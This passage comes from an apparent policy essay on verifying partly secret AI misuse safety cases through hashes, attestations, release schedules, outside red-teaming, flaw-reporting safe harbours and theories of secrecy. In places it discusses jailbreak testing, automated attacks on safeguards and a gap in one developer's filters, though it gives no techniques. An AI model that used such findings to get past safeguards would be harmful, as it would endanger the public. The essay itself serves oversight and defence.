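The random number prevents guessing. Without it, if the hidden passage were just a repair date within the next year, an attacker could hash all 365 dates and see which one matched.

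If the hashes match, the developer hasn't altered the passage since it published the hash. But the passage may have been false from the start, or may have left out the worst weakness. A developer could also prepare two versions, publish each version's hash in a different place, and later release the more flattering one. Printing a single hash beside each redaction prevents this, as long as somebody else keeps a dated copy of the page.

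The hash is also useful before any release. An auditor can include the hash of the annex they read in the attestation, and a regulator can compare it with the hash of its own copy. If Boeing's safety documents had carried hashes, FAA officials could have seen at once that two groups were working from different versions, although they would still have had to ask which version described the aircraft.

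### Proving a test result without revealing the model

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can prove that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. Suppose the invented developer publishes one hash of its classifier, including the detection threshold, and another of a set of harmful test requests. It could then prove that this classifier blocked 98 per cent of these requests. Anyone could verify this result, which depends on item F (the detection thresholds and training data), without learning the threshold or reading the requests.

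Producing such a proof takes far more computing power than running the test, so the method suits a small classifier better than a frontier model. It also leaves the most important doubts unresolved, such as whether the requests were too easy or whether the developer uses a weaker classifier for its customers. R1 depends on how long skilled people spent trying to get past the safeguards, and no proof about a calculation can show that they tried hard.

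### Which evidence an attestation can replace

An attestation works best when two competent auditors, given the same records and rules, would reach the same answer.

| Statement in the invented case | Can an attestation replace the evidence? | What the developer should still publish |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards run on every account | Yes, for the period the auditor checked | Any exemptions, in general terms |
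| The developer fixes breaches within its limit | Yes | The limit, and when the clock starts |
| The safeguards added at least 90 days in the test | Yes | The counting rules and test conditions |
| The test requests resemble those of real attackers | Only in part | How the developer chose them, and the auditor's doubts |
| The threat model covers the people and routes that matter | No | The threat model |
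| A 90-day delay keeps the risk below the threshold | No | The calculation and the estimates behind it |

The last two statements are judgements about a new kind of risk. An auditor can confirm that the developer consulted five biologists, but that doesn't show the biologists were right. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that there is little agreement about the key risks from AI, and that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended. Without agreed criteria, an attestation on these points would be another expert opinion, and readers would need the reasoning behind it to judge it.

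If part of that reasoning has to stay secret, the developer needs two separate opinions on it, as with any ambiguous evidence, and should publish both if they disagree. A single favourable opinion could lead readers to think experts had settled the question.

Outsiders also need a way to challenge the auditor. California's register will let people report misconduct by a registered auditor, which could help an expert who suspects that an auditor never ran the tests. It would be less useful against an honest auditor who accepted a poor threat model, because bad judgement isn't misconduct.

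## Setting dates and conditions for later release

With an attestation, readers have to trust somebody else who has seen the evidence. But much of the evidence in a misuse safety case becomes less dangerous with time, and the developer could then publish it. The developer probably won't do so unless it commits in advance, because nobody inside the company gains much from publishing an old list of weaknesses.

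A release rule can take three forms. The developer can set a fixed date. It can name an event that triggers release, such as the repair of a weakness, the retirement of the model or the publication of the same information elsewhere. Or it can promise a periodic review, after which the passage becomes public unless whoever wants to keep it secret can justify the secrecy.

### Ninety days to fix a software flaw

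Google's Project Zero team looks for security flaws in widely used software and reports them to the companies responsible. Before the team existed, its researchers let those companies decide when to disclose a flaw. According to Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came. The team therefore began giving companies 90 days, after which it would publish the details whether or not a fix was ready.

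Project Zero had applied its 90-day deadline to 2,131 flaws by July 2025, and only 95 had become public without a fix. These figures slightly overstate how well companies met the deadline, because Project Zero has allowed up to 14 extra days since February 2015. Of the 1,927 flaws covered since then, companies fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 in the extra time. One company responded 40 per cent faster over seven years, though it may have had other reasons to improve.

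Project Zero's deadline is credible because Project Zero already has the details and will publish them even if the company objects. The hypothetical developer would be setting its own deadline, so it could quietly ignore the date.

Until recently, the publication date also depended on when the company fixed the flaw. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, if a company fixed a flaw 47 days after it was reported, the details came out on day 77, which gave users 30 days to install the fix. Project Zero dropped this 30-day wait on 13 November 2026. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with few exceptions. The limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

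The reason is that AI lets attackers find the same flaws sooner and work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so the extra 30 days no longer protect users. With AI, Project Zero also finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't keep negotiating with companies about whether each one counts as fixed. An AI developer would have the same difficulty with the condition "when the weakness is repaired", because somebody has to decide what counts as a repair.

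Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also shortens the usual 90-day disclosure deadline, to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, not weaknesses in its own safeguards. Anthropic admits that some serious flaws are still unpublished after its existing deadline, and it has given the people responsible for that software another 30 days. This suggests that a company may extend deadlines it controls, even if it believes in them.

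Finding flaws has also become much faster than fixing them. In May 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted figures of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 fixed. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 and knew of fixes for 629, or about 12 per cent. Many of the reports were recent, so this rate can't be compared directly with Project Zero's record, but it suggests that a shorter deadline won't always produce a faster repair.

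An AI developer shouldn't copy the practice of publishing unfixed flaws. Project Zero argues that publishing them gives attackers little help, because a typical report covers only one part of an attack and anyone skilled enough to complete the attack could find other flaws. But a novice might be able to use an entry from the list of residual weaknesses (item E) without that skill.

The developer could safely copy two smaller practices. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so, without giving technical details (Willis 2025). The developer could likewise announce each new entry in item E and say when it expects to release that entry. The second practice comes from Anthropic's dashboard, which lists a hash for each finding before publication and keeps it there even if Anthropic withdraws the finding. A similar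 list of redactions would let outsiders notice if one disappeared.

### Twenty-five years for a government secret

President Obama set the main American rules on classified information in *Executive Order 13526* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009), which still appears to be in force. The Congressional Research Service (2025) described it as the government's guidance in December 2025, and a federal advisory board was preparing for one of its deadlines in May 2026.

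Officials who classify information must set a date or event for its release. If they can't choose one, the limit is normally 10 years, or up to 25 if the information is sensitive enough. They must identify themselves on the document and give a reason for classifying it. They may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. An AI developer could adopt most of these rules unchanged, although it would presumably still want to protect its trade secrets.

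Historically valuable classified records become public automatically after 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them. An agency that wants an exemption must apply to an interagency panel at least a year earlier, explain the need for secrecy, and propose a new release date or a verifiable event that would trigger release. An agency can seek an exemption if a record would reveal "current vulnerabilities" in systems important to national security, but this ground doesn't cover weaknesses that no longer exist. The National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification* lists human sources and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction among the secrets that agencies may keep for up to 75 years.

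The system works much worse than these rules suggest. People can ask an agency to release a document and, if it refuses, eventually appeal to the panel. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) shows that the panel decided 14 appeals that year, closed 44 without a decision and received 34 new ones. About 1,200 appeals were waiting. At that rate, the backlog would shrink by 24 appeals a year and take about 50 years to clear.

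The 14 decisions covered 33 documents, of which the panel released 20 in full and 6 in part. This suggests that agencies often defend secrecy for too long. It doesn't mean that most government secrets are unnecessary, because people probably appeal against the refusals they find least convincing. One set of documents, about American involvement in Laos in 1961, had been completely secret until the panel released all of it.

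The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* attributes much of the delay to referrals. The National Archives can't release another agency's secrets, so it sends the file back to that agency, which may send parts of it to several others. Each agency then does its own review. The developer can avoid this by making one person responsible for each passage.

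Even well-known records can stay secret for decades. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) criticizes the continued secrecy of a 7,000-word summary of intelligence from the three years before the September 11 attacks, which the commission that investigated the attacks had wanted released. The Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) describes nearly two decades of advocacy before the government released the summary on the 25th anniversary of the attacks. An AI developer with nine weaknesses on its list has no comparable excuse for delay, since one person could review them all in a week.

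### What AI companies have done

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had so far seen no strong evidence of misuse. But this example involves a model rather than safety evidence, and it doesn't show whether the delay prevented any harm.

Anthropic's disclosure about its contractors is a more relevant example. In August 2026, the company told the public about a gap in its safeguards that had closed in April. Four months is fairly quick, but readers of its February report had not been told when to expect the news. No frontier developer appears to have published a timetable for restoring redacted passages, or a full account of the safeguard weaknesses in a model it has retired.

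### A schedule for the invented case

The invented developer could publish this schedule with its safety case. All periods run from the date of publication.

| Withheld material | Trigger for release | Latest date | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entry in item E, including the text behind redaction E1 | 30 days after a test confirms the repair on every model the developer offers | 6 months | Head of safeguards |
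| Detection thresholds (item F) | The developer has replaced the classifier, and no current one uses similar thresholds | 18 months | Head of safeguards |
| Training data (item F) | The developer has replaced the classifier, and a biologist has removed the dangerous examples | 2 years, then a yearly review of the rest | Head of biosecurity |
| Capability results for each task (item B) | Outside biologists agree that the details would no longer help a novice | 2 years, then a yearly review of anything still secret | Head of biosecurity |
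| Exact repair times (item G) | The developer has repaired every breach in the log | 12 months | Head of incident response |

The developer should print each person's name beside the job title. These people can release material early, but they shouldn't be able to postpone the latest release date on their own. To postpone it, they would have to apply to a cleared reviewer or a regulator a month beforehand, explain the harm that publication would cause now, and propose a new date no more than six months away. The developer should publicly disclose any extension it gets.

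If nobody grants an extension, the material becomes public on the latest date, except for weaknesses that are still open and details that would directly help someone build a weapon. If a weakness is still open on that date, the developer should face a penalty that doesn't endanger the public. It should have to withdraw claim R1 and restrict access to the model until it has repaired the weakness.

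Suppose the developer repairs the two weaknesses behind redaction E1 on day 40 and a test confirms the repair on day 50. It would publish the affected layers and the method on day 80. An outside expert could then judge whether the red team had tried hard enough to support the measured delay of 95 days.

When it files the confidential annex, the developer could make the dates credible by giving the regulator written permission to publish each passage once its latest date has passed and the conditions for release are met. The regulator would then be in much the same position as Project Zero. All the dates fall well within the five years for which California and New York require developers to keep the unredacted text, though repeated extensions could run past that limit.

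The developer needs a separate rule for leaks. Under the American order, a leak doesn't automatically end a document's secrecy, whereas Project Zero may publish details that others have already made public. Either approach could suit the developer, depending on the leak. If attackers are openly sharing a working method, withholding it protects very little. But if the leak is only a rumour, an official announcement would confirm that the method works. R1 has lapsed in both cases, so the developer should say so immediately, but publish the method only after repairing the weakness.

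### Successor models with the same weakness

The strongest objection to any such schedule is that a list of a model's weaknesses may still be dangerous to publish after the model is retired. Developers often reuse training data, classifiers and methods, so an attack on the old model may also work on its successor.

The risk grows with the length of the list. Suppose each of the nine weaknesses has a 30 per cent chance of surviving in the next model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.7⁹, or about 96 per cent. If the developer published the whole list on the day it retired the old model, attackers would almost certainly learn of a weakness they could still use.

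This is why the schedule releases entries one at a time, after testing them on every current model. The test must miss very few of the weaknesses that survive. Suppose it detects 90 per cent of them. Out of 100 weaknesses, 30 survive and the test misses 3, so 3 of the 73 that pass are still dangerous, or about 4 per cent. If the developer publishes six entries that passed, there is a 22 per cent chance that at least one still works. With a test that detects 99 per cent, that chance is under 3 per cent.

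Other companies' models may have the same weakness, and the developer can't test all of them thoroughly. The developer should warn those companies privately as soon as it finds the weakness, and tell them when it plans to publish. A company that needs more time could ask the reviewer for an extension, but would have to show that its model was affected.

The objection has limits, because a developer could always say that some future model might bring an old weakness back, and use that possibility to keep everything secret forever. To justify continued secrecy, the developer should have to name a current model that has the weakness, just as an American agency must point to a current vulnerability.

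If a weakness persists for years, the developer can still publish its history without revealing the method. Outsiders could learn when the red team found the weakness, how much delay the safeguards still added, how long it stayed open and whether R1 was true at the time. Critics could use all of these facts, which would be of little help to an attacker.

### Evidence that arrives after the decision

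Delayed release comes too late to change the decision to launch. R1 lasts six months at most, but the model may have had millions of users by the time an expert reads the evidence behind it. A release date therefore can't replace a good gist, a cleared reviewer or an advocate, and it doesn't answer a serious doubt that an expert raises before launch.

Late release lets outsiders check how honest the developer has been. Suppose an expert initially expects 80 per cent of the developer's gists to be fair, and gives that opinion the same weight as ten past examples, eight of them fair. The developer then releases 20 withheld passages. If all 20 match their gists, the expert's estimate rises to 28 out of 30, or 93 per cent. If five of the gists were misleading, it falls to 23 out of 30, or 77 per cent. This works only if the developer can't choose which passages to release, since it would choose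 the flattering ones. A hash published when the passages were withheld would also show that the developer hadn't rewritten them.

The prospect of release may deter false claims as well. An employee who writes "at least 90 days" will be more careful if outsiders will read the test records next year, and California's Attorney General could use those records to show that a public statement was misleading. The deterrent is weaker if the people responsible expect to have left by then, or if nobody reads the released records.

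Old evidence can also affect the next launch decision. A developer that reuses its classifiers probably reuses its red team and counting rules too, so a mistake in the old safety case may well reappear in the new one. The developer should therefore release whatever old evidence it safely can at least a month before launching a successor. Biologists who discover from the old records that the graders ignored useful but incomplete answers can then ask whether the same thing happened in the new test while there is still time to repeat the test.

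## Checking a partly secret safety case from the outside

Until the hypothetical developer releases the withheld evidence, experts and citizens without special access have only the public version of the safety case, the developer's earlier publications and, if they have an ordinary account, the model itself. They can still use these to dispute much of a misuse argument.

### What outsiders can dispute on paper

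People can argue about how much risk is acceptable without seeing the secret evidence. Suppose the developer adopts the example threshold from Buhl and colleagues, a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. A citizen could ask whether that limit covers one model or the whole industry. If 40 models each only just met it, the combined chance could be about one in 250,000 per year. The citizen could also ask why an attack that killed 900 people wouldn't count.

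An expert can test the threat model against the developer's own figures. Claim R1, the 90-day delay, assumes that the novice needs about 60 answers from this model. A biologist might object that the novice could get 40 of them from another company's model with weaker safeguards. The biologist knows from the public version that collecting 60 answers takes 30 days without safeguards and 120 to 130 days with them, using the red team's best method. At the same rates, the remaining 20 answers would take 10 days without safeguards and 40 to 43 days with them, so the delay would be only 30 to 33 days. The developer might have a good reply, such as evidence that other models' answers are worse, but that reply wouldn't be in its list of residual weaknesses (item E).

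Outside readers can also challenge the logic and scope. The developer's top claim covers only novices, so even a reader who accepts every step has no reason to think the safeguards would stop a trained biologist. R1 also assumes that people can reach the model only through the developer's own service, so it doesn't apply to a stolen copy.

The blog post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* shows how much an outsider can learn from public documents alone. It examines what four companies said about their biological safeguards up to August 2025. Anthropic said its security protected its models against most attackers, including organised criminals. But its security standard excluded insiders who had access, or could request access, to systems that process model weights. The author objected that the exclusion probably covered many people, and that an outside hacker could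 break in through any one of them. Anthropic had added the exclusion just before it had to meet the standard. The author presumed Anthropic couldn't have met the old version, which is plausible but can't be proved from the documents.

That criticism depended on comparing two versions of the same standard, so developers should keep old versions online. Anthropic does this for the goals in its safety roadmap.

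The author also found claims with hardly any evidence behind them. Google DeepMind's report didn't even specify that the company used classifiers to block dangerous answers. xAI said it had "filters" against weapons-related abuse but didn't explain what they were or how well they worked. Both companies may have had good safeguards, but a critic can reject an unsupported claim without showing that it's false.

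### Testing the model

An outside tester who finds a way through the safeguards that adds less than 90 days has won the argument about R1 without reading item E. A failed attempt shows much less, because the tester may have lacked skill or time. Testers also shouldn't try to obtain real weapon instructions. They can use milder requests, but the developer may then reply that the safeguards are stricter with dangerous ones.

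Some companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, but often on terms that limit public discussion. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty and runs private campaigns for some, including those that concern biology. In its biology programme, OpenAI chooses testers from applicants, who must sign a confidentiality agreement. A tester who finds the best evidence against a misuse argument may therefore be unable to publish it.

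An unclaimed bounty is also weaker evidence than it used to be. Anthropic compared an automated system for attacking safeguards with human bounty hunters, using eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months. If attackers can build similar systems, a developer that reports only what human testers achieved will overstate how long its safeguards would delay them.

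### Reporting flaws and protecting testers

In 2025, Shayne Longpre of MIT and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere proposed three changes to help outsiders report flaws in AI systems. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws* (2025) summarises them:

- a standard report form, with rules of good conduct for testers
- "safe harbours" that protect testers who follow those rules from lawsuits and account bans
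- a Disclosure Coordination Center to pass reports between companies and track what each company does about them

A shared centre could help because a flaw in one model often exists in others. Safe harbours could protect outside researchers, whose tests of a safeguard can look exactly like attacks on it. According to Stanford HAI, an earlier study of seven leading developers found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research.

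Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws and only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned AI risks. Few policies covered reports of jailbreaks, the flaws most relevant to a misuse argument.

The report form has made the most progress. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a working demonstration with only six compulsory questions, which can send one report to many developers, security bodies and public databases. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to it. The researchers also surveyed 12 existing reporting systems and found that only three let people report anonymously. They found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors.

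An outsider who sends a copy of a flaw report to an independent body has a dated record that the developer doesn't control, so the developer can't plausibly claim that it never heard of the flaw. But Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether their system leads to more reports or faster repairs. They also acknowledge that a central store of flaws would attract attackers, which is why their system doesn't keep the reports. A developer that receives a report has no duty to reply or to withdraw a safety claim.

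Legal protection for outside testers is still mostly voluntary. HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a safe harbour for AI research in January. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue good-faith testers, to relax some terms of service for them, and to support them if somebody else sues. The safe harbour covers only systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer, but its announcement didn't list any company that had adopted the new terms.

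The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that HackerOne's chief legal officer doubts this policy covers all AI research. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found that none of the ten state bills included a safe harbour for a related group, security researchers who use AI models in their work.

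A safe harbour shouldn't protect everyone who claims to be a researcher, because attackers could make the same claim. Brundage and colleagues would protect only testers who follow published rules, report responsibly and don't take sensitive data. They point out that a developer can promise this protection by contract without waiting for a law. The invented developer could also let testers immediately publish the delay they measured, as long as they keep the method secret until the developer has fixed the weakness.

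### What outsiders can't reach

Outsiders can't inspect item E, the detection thresholds or the red team's records. They can see that the list has nine weaknesses, but they can't find out whether it leaves any out. They also can't test models that a company uses only internally, or see how the safeguards behave on other people's accounts.

For this last reason, outside testers could not have found the gap in Anthropic's safeguards for contractors. About 50,000 people used the unfiltered access, according to The Next Web, but a tester with an ordinary account would have encountered working classifiers. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, published while the gap was open, said that some companies' safeguards seemed adequate if enabled, but that it was unclear whether they were always on. This doubt was justified, but the author had no way to settle it.

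### Deep and shallow secrets

*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) explains why some gaps are worse than others. A secret is shallow if people know somebody is withholding something from them, and deep if they don't. Between these extremes, depth varies with how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. The redacted appendix in Anthropic's February report is a fairly shallow secret, because readers know that it exists but not what it is about. The contractor gap was a deep secret from the public until August 2026.

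Pozen argues that deep secrets, whose existence outsiders don't suspect, are much harder to justify than shallow ones, whose contents alone are hidden. People can't object to a secret, request it or sue over it unless they suspect that it exists. Those who keep a deep secret therefore never have to give reasons for it, and a small group that answers to nobody is likely to make worse or more selfish decisions. Yet secret-keepers can usually reveal that a secret exists, and its general subject, without revealing its contents.

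Pozen accepts that even a small disclosure can help an adversary work out the rest. This risk is low for the invented developer, because attackers already assume that its safeguards have weaknesses and would learn little from an announcement that a list exists.

Once outsiders know that something has been withheld, they can at least question the reasons. On the first page of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company says it left out proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and preliminary analyses it was still refining. The exclusion of preliminary analyses deserves a challenge because they might contain early doubts about the safeguards, and being unfinished doesn't make them dangerous to publish.

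A shallow secret can still hide wrongdoing. The law professor Jenny-Brooke Condon thinks scholars have neglected this problem. It matters, then, who has read the hidden part. Anthropic shares the full version of its safety roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The group is large, but most of its members work for the company. Pozen cares more about the variety of people who know a secret than their number, so one outside biologist might add more than another hundred employees.

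### Whether people can debate the decision to keep a secret

The political scientist Dennis Thompson defended some government secrecy on a condition. The argument of Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Some policies that citizens would want can work only if part of them stays secret.
2. Citizens can't approve a particular secret in advance, because learning it would end the secrecy.
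3. They can still debate which kinds of secret to allow, who should keep them and for how long.
4. Secrecy is therefore justified only if the decision to keep the secret is itself open to public debate.

The hypothetical developer can meet this condition by publishing its release schedule. Citizens can then argue that six months is too long to withhold weaknesses, even if they don't know what the weaknesses are. A rule to withhold "anything sensitive" would give them no time limit to dispute.

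The comparison with government is imperfect, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. The developer can point out that elected legislators in California and New York allowed necessary redactions. In Pozen's view, such public authorisation can make secrecy legitimate if people use it faithfully and somebody reviews their decisions afterwards. But nobody outside the company has to check each redaction, so the developer's claim to democratic approval is weak on the second condition.

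### Whether people can check what they are told

In her 2002 lectures *A Question of Trust*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the aim should be to trust people who deserve it, since more trust isn't good in itself. That requires claims people can understand and check. Releasing a large number of documents may not help, because few people can interpret them and falsehoods can go unnoticed among them. On this view, a developer should care more about whether outsiders can test its claims than about how much it discloses.

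R1 does well by this standard because it is specific enough for a tester to disprove. Thousands of pages of test logs with no clear claim would do worse. But the developer chooses which claims to make checkable, and could choose only those it expects to pass. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a dissertation on secrecy, also concludes that disclosure is rarely enough, and proposes adversarial practices to challenge unjustified secrecy. For a safety case, that might mean an advocate who argues against the secret evidence.

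### What people exposed to the risk are owed

A critic could reply that checkable claims and expert reviewers aren't enough when the harm could be catastrophic:

1. By releasing the model, the developer exposes millions of people to a small risk of mass death. They haven't agreed to it and can't avoid it.
2. Anyone who imposes a serious risk on others owes them a justification.
3. People haven't received a justification if they have only heard that somebody else found it convincing.
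4. The developer therefore owes the people at risk reasons that they can assess for themselves.

The claim that an expert's assurance can't count as a justification is the most doubtful step. Publishing item E would increase the danger to the people who are owed the reasons, and they might sensibly prefer that a few trusted experts read it for them. Kant's test of publicity, which Pozen discusses, helps separate acceptable secrets from unacceptable ones. Under this test, a policy is unjust if it could work only while people didn't know about it. A policy of hiding weaknesses until they are repaired would still work if everyone knew about it, but a policy of hiding them because they would put off customers would not.

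The critic's argument remains strong for information that wouldn't help an attacker. The developer should publish its threshold, its estimate of how many people would attempt misuse, and its reasons for thinking the model's benefits justify the remaining risk. An attacker gains almost nothing from these, so the developer can't withhold them on security grounds.

### Reading a real document

OpenAI published the announcement *Path to Astra* on 1 September 2026, before releasing its Astra model. The company had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploit them without human guidance. It argued that its safeguards nevertheless "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The document makes the central claim of a safety case but isn't a full one.

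OpenAI defines the dangerous ability precisely and admits that the model has it, which gives critics something definite to discuss. But it doesn't state how much risk would be too much. The main claim relies on the word "sufficiently", which no test result could prove wrong, so it fails O'Neill's standard. People exposed to cyberattacks also can't judge whether they would accept the remaining risk.

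The main evidence on misuse is that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI doesn't report the number or difficulty of the requests. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59 per cent chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting through at least once. The real chance might be much lower, because repeated attempts aren't independent and other safeguards may catch what the model doesn't refuse. A critic should therefore ask for attackers' success rate against all the safeguards together, which OpenAI doesn't provide.

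The threat model covers malicious users and harmful actions by the model itself, but OpenAI doesn't discuss theft of the model, even though a thief could remove most of the safeguards. OpenAI was also still testing the safeguards with a new round of attacks when it announced its conclusion. A critic could ask which results would have changed that conclusion.

OpenAI told readers that more detail on its safeguard tests would appear in the system card, a technical report published when the model launched. The missing detail was therefore a shallow secret, since readers knew it existed and roughly when to expect it. But outsiders who waited for it would have had no time to object before the launch.

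### A checklist

A reader can ask these questions about any partly secret safety case. A bad answer leaves part of the argument unproven, though it doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

| Question | What a bad answer looks like |
|---|---|
| What harm does the case cover, and how much risk is acceptable? | "We have sufficiently reduced the risk", with no level that would count as too high |
| Who might misuse the model, and how? | Only the attackers that the safeguards were designed to stop |
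| Does the conclusion follow from the claims? | The evidence is about novices, but the conclusion is about everyone |
| When does the argument stop holding? | No expiry date, or an important exclusion in a footnote |
| What has changed since the last report? | A new definition or counting rule, with no explanation |
| Does the evidence justify the stated confidence? | One percentage, without the number of tests or how hard they were |
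| What is missing, and which conclusions depend on it? | "We have removed some sensitive details" |
| Who outside the company has read the missing part, and may they publish a disagreement? | "Independent experts reviewed our work", with no names or terms |
| What happens when an outsider reports a flaw? | An email address, with no protection for the tester and no promise to reply |
| What would make the developer withdraw the claim? | "We are always improving our safeguards" |
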